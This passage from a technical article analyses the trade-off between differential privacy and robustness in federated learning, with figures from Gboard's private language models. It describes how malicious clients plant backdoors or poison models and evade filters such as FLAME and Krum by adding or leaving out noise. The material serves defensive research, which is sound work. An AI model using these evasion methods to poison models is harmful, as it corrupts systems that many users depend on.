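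The noise multiplier is z = σn/S, so a server that keeps S and σ fixed can raise z by selecting more clients. The table shows the effect of selecting more clients with Sun and colleagues' clipping bound of 5, using noise of 0.025 on the average and δ = 10⁻⁵. One client in 30 is malicious, as in their main tests.

| Clients per round | z | ε for one participation | Malicious clients per round | Their joint push ÷ noise |
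|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 | 54 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 5.3 | 6 or 7 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.98 | 33 | 6.7 |

With 1,000 clients a round, ε for one participation is just under 1, even though the average contains no more noise than before. Ten known participations would raise ε to only 3.2, compared with about 320 with the cohort of 30.

The last column stays the same because the number of attackers grows in proportion to the cohort. If a fraction β of the cohort is malicious, the attackers can jointly move the average by βS, whatever the cohort's size. Here that shift is 0.167 per round, or 6.7 times the noise, and over T rounds the ratio of shift to noise grows by a factor of √T, as before.

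Group privacy leads to the same result. One client in the cohort of 1,000 has a ρ of 0.02 per round. For 33 colluding clients, ρ is 33² times as large, or about 22, the same as for one client in the cohort of 30.

A larger cohort therefore gives each client more privacy but doesn't protect the model better against a given fraction of attackers. It helps against a fixed number of attackers only if the added clients are new and honest. If the server draws more clients from the same population, it will draw more of the attackers too.

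McMahan and colleagues' word predictor had a respectable privacy guarantee of ε = 4.6, but its noise would mask malicious users poorly. With S = 15, σ = 0.003 and 5,000 users a round, a malicious 1% of users could push the model by 0.15 in each round, which is 50 times the noise. In Sun and colleagues' setting, the same fraction could push the model by only twice the noise. The model with the real guarantee is 25 times worse on this measure because it gets its privacy from the large cohort rather than from heavy noise.

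The noise could hide the influence of a very small fraction of malicious clients. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, their total push over 300 rounds in Sun and colleagues' setting would be only 0.15, about a third of the accumulated noise. But with a push that small, clipping would already have made the attack nearly harmless.

Small consortia cannot get privacy this way. With S = 5, twenty hospitals would need noise of 0.25 on every parameter to reach z = 1, which is ten times the level in the table.

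### Google's keyboard models

Google relies on large cohorts to train language models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, with published client-level privacy guarantees. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) recommends that developers first run small simulations to find the highest noise multiplier at which the model is still useful, then raise the multiplier and the number of clients per round in proportion until they meet the privacy target. Since z and n rise together, the noise on the average stays the same for a given clipping bound, as in the table above. If there aren't enough clients, the developers use the largest cohort they can and accept a less useful model.

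The Spanish model with ρ = 0.81, deployed in February 2022, was the first in production with a formal privacy guarantee. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a year later Google was using the same training method for ten languages and regional variants, and required differential privacy for all new language models in the keyboard's production features.

*Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) reports privacy guarantees for two later models, each trained for 1,200 rounds. The Indian English model has ρ = 0.42 and ε = 5.95, and the US English model has ρ = 0.5 and ε = 6.55, both at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A timer on each phone enforces a minimum number of rounds between its user's contributions. A longer gap gave the Indian English model a stronger guarantee than an earlier version had.

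These are real guarantees, in the range that Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable. They also imply some protection against a single malicious phone. In the linear model above, ρ is half the square of the ratio of push to noise, so at ρ = 0.5 that ratio is at most 1, even for a phone that takes part as often as the timer allows. (Google's method correlates the noise between rounds, so the formula √T/z does not apply directly, but the limit from ρ does.)

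The protection does not extend to a large group. In a network of ten million phones, 100 colluding phones are only 0.001% of the clients, but if each takes part as often as it can, the ratio can reach 100 and their joint ρ can reach 5,000. The noise will not limit the influence of such a group, so the defence has to rely on clipping.

### Filtering before adding noise

If clients trust the server with their updates, it can filter out suspicious ones, average the rest and add noise to the result. Filtering makes it harder to work out how much noise the guarantee needs. With plain averaging, one client can change the result by at most S/n. Krum copies a single update, so a change in one client's data can make it pick a different one and move the result by up to 2S. With 30 clients and S = 5, Krum raises the sensitivity from 0.17 to 10, and the noise has to grow in proportion. A clustering filter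 such as FLAME's has a similar problem, since one client can affect whether other clients' updates pass.

Statisticians have found estimators that avoid this. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) cites two 2022 studies, by Georgiev and Hopkins and by Hopkins and colleagues, which showed that privacy and robustness help each other when the server is trusted. This is plausible, because both require a result that hardly changes when a few inputs do. The harder case is a server that follows the protocol but might try to learn about the clients from what it receives. Hospitals and banks may have to assume this even of a server they run together.

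### Why local noise gets in the way

Clients that don't trust the server must add noise to their updates before sending them. Each update then has to be private by itself, which takes noise of zS per parameter instead of the zS/n used in the central scheme. Averaging reduces this noise by a factor of √n, leaving √n times as much as under the central scheme. With 1,000 clients, S = 5 and z = 5, each client adds noise of 25, and the average has noise of 0.79 instead of 0.025.

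This noise also removes the information that robust aggregation needs. Robust rules pick out updates that differ from the others, so they work best when honest updates resemble each other. Suppose two honest clients have identical updates of length 1 in a model with 100,000 parameters, and each adds noise of only 0.01 per parameter. The noise in each update has a length of about 3.2. The cosine similarity between the two updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, falls from 1 to about 0.09.

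Clipping at the server also becomes less useful. The noisy updates have a length of about 3.3, so clipping them to 1 would shrink the useful part to 0.3. If the server instead raises the bound to 3.3, an attacker who leaves out the noise can use the whole length for the attack.

#### The dependence on model size

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, analysed the conflict for clients that each send one noisy gradient per step. "Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for participants that may behave arbitrarily. The proofs of many robust rules require the honest gradients to vary little compared with the length of the true gradient:

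(typical distance of an honest gradient from the true one) / (length of the true gradient) ≤ k

The limit k depends on the rule and on the share of malicious clients. Privacy noise adds to the distance in each of the model's d parameters, so the noise's total length grows with √d. Clipping caps the true gradient's length regardless of d. A client can reduce the noise by increasing its batch size b, because each example then has less effect on the average.

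For a rule called MDA, which averages the group of gradients that lie closest together, the condition can hold only if the malicious share is at most

Cb / (8√d + Cb), where C = ε / √(ln(1.25/δ))

and ε is the privacy loss of one step. Guerraoui and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, and conclude that each client would need a batch of more than 5,000 examples. Even this is optimistic. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a batch of 5,000 allows only 3.2% of clients to be malicious, and tolerating 20% would take a batch of about 38,000. With a more ordinary batch of 128, the limit is 0.08%.

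Guerraoui and colleagues also tested a very small model, with 69 parameters, trained to recognise phishing websites. Five of the 11 clients were malicious. With batches of 10, the noise impaired training even without an attack. With batches of 50, training withstood either the noise or the attack alone, but the two together noticeably reduced the model's performance. With batches of 500, the model did about as well under both as with neither. They therefore say that the conflict may be hard to resolve in practice, but is "not about an impossibility in the strict sense".

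Their privacy figures apply to single steps, which makes the combination look easier than it is. If every step had ε = 1, the total ε over the experiment's 1,000 steps would be about 49, before any reduction from choosing examples at random. However, the condition on the gradients is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, and Allouah and colleagues point out that a rule that fails it may still withstand the attack.

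#### A lower limit on the error

Allouah and colleagues replaced this condition with a limit that holds for any training method. In their setting there are n clients, of which up to f are malicious, and each honest client has m records. The server may be curious, so everything that passes between it and a client has to satisfy record-level differential privacy over the whole of training. G measures how much the gradients differ between honest clients because their data differ. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the error must then be at least

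d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

where the error is the amount by which the model's loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss.

| Part of the error | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| d/(ε²nm²) | Privacy noise, even if every client is honest | More clients, more records per client, a larger ε or a smaller model |
| (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) | The extra cost of having privacy and robustness together | A smaller malicious share, more records per client or a larger ε |
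| (f/n) · G² | Attackers, who can hide among honest clients that differ, even without privacy noise | A smaller malicious share or more similar data |

Suppose 100 hospitals with 1,000 records each train a model with a million parameters, and ten of the hospitals are malicious. Combining privacy with defences against the malicious hospitals adds a hundred-thousandth of the error that privacy alone causes, because the ratio between the two is f/d, the number of attackers divided by the number of parameters. Neural networks nearly always have more parameters than there are attackers, so on this measure the combination adds little to the error that privacy already causes. This changes the interpretation of Guerraoui and colleagues' result, since the error does grow with the size of the model, but mainly because of the privacy noise.

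If the consortium grows to 200 hospitals and the malicious share, f/n, stays at 10%, the error due to privacy halves, while the errors that depend on f/n stay the same. This matches the cohort calculation above, although the trust assumption and the unit of privacy differ.

Allouah and colleagues designed a training method that reaches this limit, up to a logarithmic factor, for a class of simple (strongly convex) problems. Its aggregation rule, SMEA, considers every group of n − f updates and averages the group whose members vary least in their most variable direction. Common rules such as the median have a weaker guarantee, in which the extra error is d times larger. In the hospital example, the extra error would be ten times the error from privacy instead of a hundred-thousandth of it. SMEA as defined has to compare about 17 trillion groups to leave out ten of 100 hospitals, but only 462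 groups for 11 clients with five attackers, so it suits small consortia best.

These results have little bearing on backdoors, because a model can have a very low loss on honest clients' data and still respond to a trigger that never occurs in them. They also cover only the loss on the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that on new data, attackers who send arbitrary updates can do more harm than those who only poison their data. The lower limit also assumes that ε is below 1, so it doesn't apply to the much larger values that come with weak noise.

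### What local noise did to six defences

The experiments in *Your Privacy My Cloak* show the conflict. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) with 30 clients per round, six of them malicious. The attackers put a white square on half of their images and labelled those images as a digit of their choice. Honest clients trained with DP-SGD on their own devices, which gave a record-level guarantee. In the main comparison, about half of each client's images showed a single digit, so the data differed between honest clients.

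The attackers either added the required noise or left it out. The next table gives the results against FLAME, which discards outlying updates before it clips and adds noise.

| ε | Noise left out: attack success | Noise left out: malicious updates kept | Noise added: attack success | Noise added: malicious updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2% | 65% | 41% |
| 5 | 11% | 2% | 69% | 37% |
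| 10 | 11% | 4% | 13% | 10% |

A success rate of 11% probably means there was no backdoor, since about a tenth of the test images show the chosen digit anyway. FLAME therefore stopped, at all three privacy levels, the attackers who left out the noise. At ε = 5, the same attackers could get past it by following the privacy rules. FLAME kept 37% of their updates and 59% of the honest ones, so the malicious share of updates fell only from 20% to about 14%.

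Local noise at ε = 5 hid the backdoor from FLAME but did little to stop it directly. Without any filter, attackers who added noise succeeded 97% of the time at ε = 5 and 77% at ε = 1.

At ε = 10, the noise was roughly half as strong, FLAME could recognise most of the malicious updates again, and the model was 89% accurate. This is the best combination in these tests, but ε = 10 is at the upper end of the reasonable range and the guarantee is only for individual records. The 60,000 training images are split among 120 clients, so each client holds about 500, and the guarantee for all of one client's records together is far weaker.

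Whether weak noise is better for security than strong noise depends on where the noise is added. Weak differential privacy normally adds it at the server after averaging, so it can't hide anything from a filter that inspects the updates first. Noise that clients add locally can hide malicious updates from the filter, especially as it approaches the level that a good privacy guarantee requires. An operator who combines local privacy with a filter should therefore test them together, because a filter that works at ε = 10 may fail at ε = 5.

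The masking effect also depended on the data. When every client had a similar mix of digits, FLAME held the attackers to 11% at ε = 5 even if they added noise, and kept only 2% of their updates. Honest clients in real networks usually have different data, so the less favourable result is more relevant, but we can't tell from one dataset where the threshold lies for others.

#### Filters that remove the honest clients

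Some of the other defences failed in the opposite way, doing worse when the attackers left out the noise. Against a version of Krum that keeps several updates, attackers at ε = 5 succeeded 77% of the time with noise and practically always without it. Krum favours updates that lie close to others. The attackers' noiseless updates were close together, while noise had spread the honest ones apart, so Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones. This raised the attackers' share of the updates from 20% to about 37%. The difference was even larger for FreqFed, a filter that compares updates by their frequency components. Attackers succeeded against it 12% of the time with noise and 100% without.

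An attacker who knows the filter can choose whichever of the two approaches works better, and at ε = 5 the better one succeeded at least 69% of the time against each of the six defences. *Your Privacy My Cloak* also presents a new attack in which malicious clients coordinate their noise. This attack defeated nearly every defence at ε = 5, but it did not defeat FLAME at ε = 10.

*Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Qi, Wang and Huang, 2024) had already described how noise turns honest clients into outliers. In its experiments, 15% of clients were malicious, and honest clients clipped their whole updates before adding noise. An existing backdoor attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time without privacy noise, but only 3% to 17% with it. Qi, Wang and Huang then designed an attack for noisy training, in which malicious clients leave out the noise and make their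 updates as long as the noisy ones. This attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

That result is less clear-cut than it looks, because the new attack planted something like a usual backdoor only on MNIST, where main-task accuracy fell from 98% to 92%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 45% to 10%, so the model had apparently learned to give the attacker's answer for every input. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 78% to 50%, which any operator would notice. The experiments still show that the earlier success rates of 3% to 17% depended on attackers who had not adapted to the noise.

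Qi and colleagues propose a filter for this situation. The server averages all the entries of each update and discards the updates with the largest averages. Random noise mostly cancels out when averaged, whereas an enlarged malicious update tends to have a larger average. They report that the filter works on all three datasets. An attacker who knows the test could try to keep the average small, so the filter needs the same adaptive testing as the defences it is meant to replace.

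### Untargeted poisoning under local privacy

Attackers can also exploit local privacy to ruin a model's accuracy. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested three training protocols on three datasets against attackers who tried to make the model as inaccurate as possible. One was the local scheme that Naseri and colleagues used, in which attackers gain influence by not adding noise.

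The damage can be particularly hard to repair under local privacy. If training fails, the server can't simply start again, because the honest clients may have used up their privacy budgets.

Another of the protocols, LDP-FL, makes it easy to calculate the attacker's advantage. The server specifies a range for each parameter, with centre c and half-width r. A client doesn't send its actual value but one of two permitted values:

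c ± r · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The client chooses between the two permitted values at random, with probabilities set so that the average equals its true parameter. At ε = 1, the permitted values lie 2.2r above and below the centre of the range. An honest client whose parameter is at the top of the range, r above the centre, sends the higher value 73% of the time, so its average report equals its true value.

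A malicious client can send the higher value every time, and the server can't reject it because honest clients send that value too. At ε = 1, this gives the attacker 2.2 times as much influence as the most extreme honest client. At ε = 0.1, the permitted values lie 20r from the centre and the ratio rises to 20, so stronger privacy makes each dishonest report more influential. The two-value format still caps the attacker's influence, which the other two protocols do only if the server also clips.

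Wang, Tong and colleagues also adapted their attacks to a version of Krum and to the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. They report that the attacks could still greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Together with the backdoor results, this is strong evidence against simply adding an existing robust rule to a local privacy scheme.

### Keeping updates secret without local noise

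The conflict would largely disappear if clients could hide their updates from the server and still add noise only once, to the final result. Ordinary secure aggregation is not enough, because it prevents the server from comparing updates. Researchers have tried to work around this by changing either the noise or the computation.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes CafCor, a method in which every pair of clients shares a secret random seed and uses it to add correlated noise. This noise can hide each update and still largely cancel out when the server combines them. But if a filter discards one client's update, the noise its partners added may not cancel, so the method has to combine the noise and the robust rule with care. The researchers prove that CafCor is much more accurate than local privacy and approaches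 the accuracy of a trusted server, even if malicious clients collude with the server. The result still assumes that each pair of honest clients can keep its seed secret.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) changes the computation and uses no central server. Its protocol finds an approximate median for each parameter by asking all participants a series of yes-or-no questions. If the possible values run from −1 to 1, the first question is whether a participant's value is at most 0. If more than half say yes, the median is probably below 0, and the next question is whether the value is at most −0.5. Eight questions narrow the median to within 0.01.

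Small committees of participants hold the individual answers in encoded pieces and use secure multi-party computation to add them up without anyone seeing them. The committees also check that each answer is a valid yes or no, so a malicious participant can change a count by at most one. They add Gaussian noise to each count before revealing it, which gives client-level privacy. The protocol tolerates up to just under a quarter of participants being malicious. Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants and report that the busiest participant had to send almost a thousand times less data than under the closest competing method.

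Giskard also needs its large scale for privacy. With eight questions and a privacy loss of ρ, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of √(8/(2ρ)), which is about 2.8 participants at ρ = 0.5. But privacy losses add up across a model's parameters. To keep the total at 0.5 for one round of a model with 100,000 parameters, each parameter can use only 0.000005, which raises the noise on each count to about 900. That much noise hardly matters among a million participants, but it would make the answers useless among 1,000.

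The median also leaves a malicious minority with some influence. Suppose 20% of participants are malicious and always answer as if their values were very high. The protocol then finds the 62.5th percentile of the honest participants' values instead of the 50th. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the attackers can shift every parameter by about 0.3 standard deviations in each round. Adding participants does not reduce this shift as long as 20% of them are malicious.
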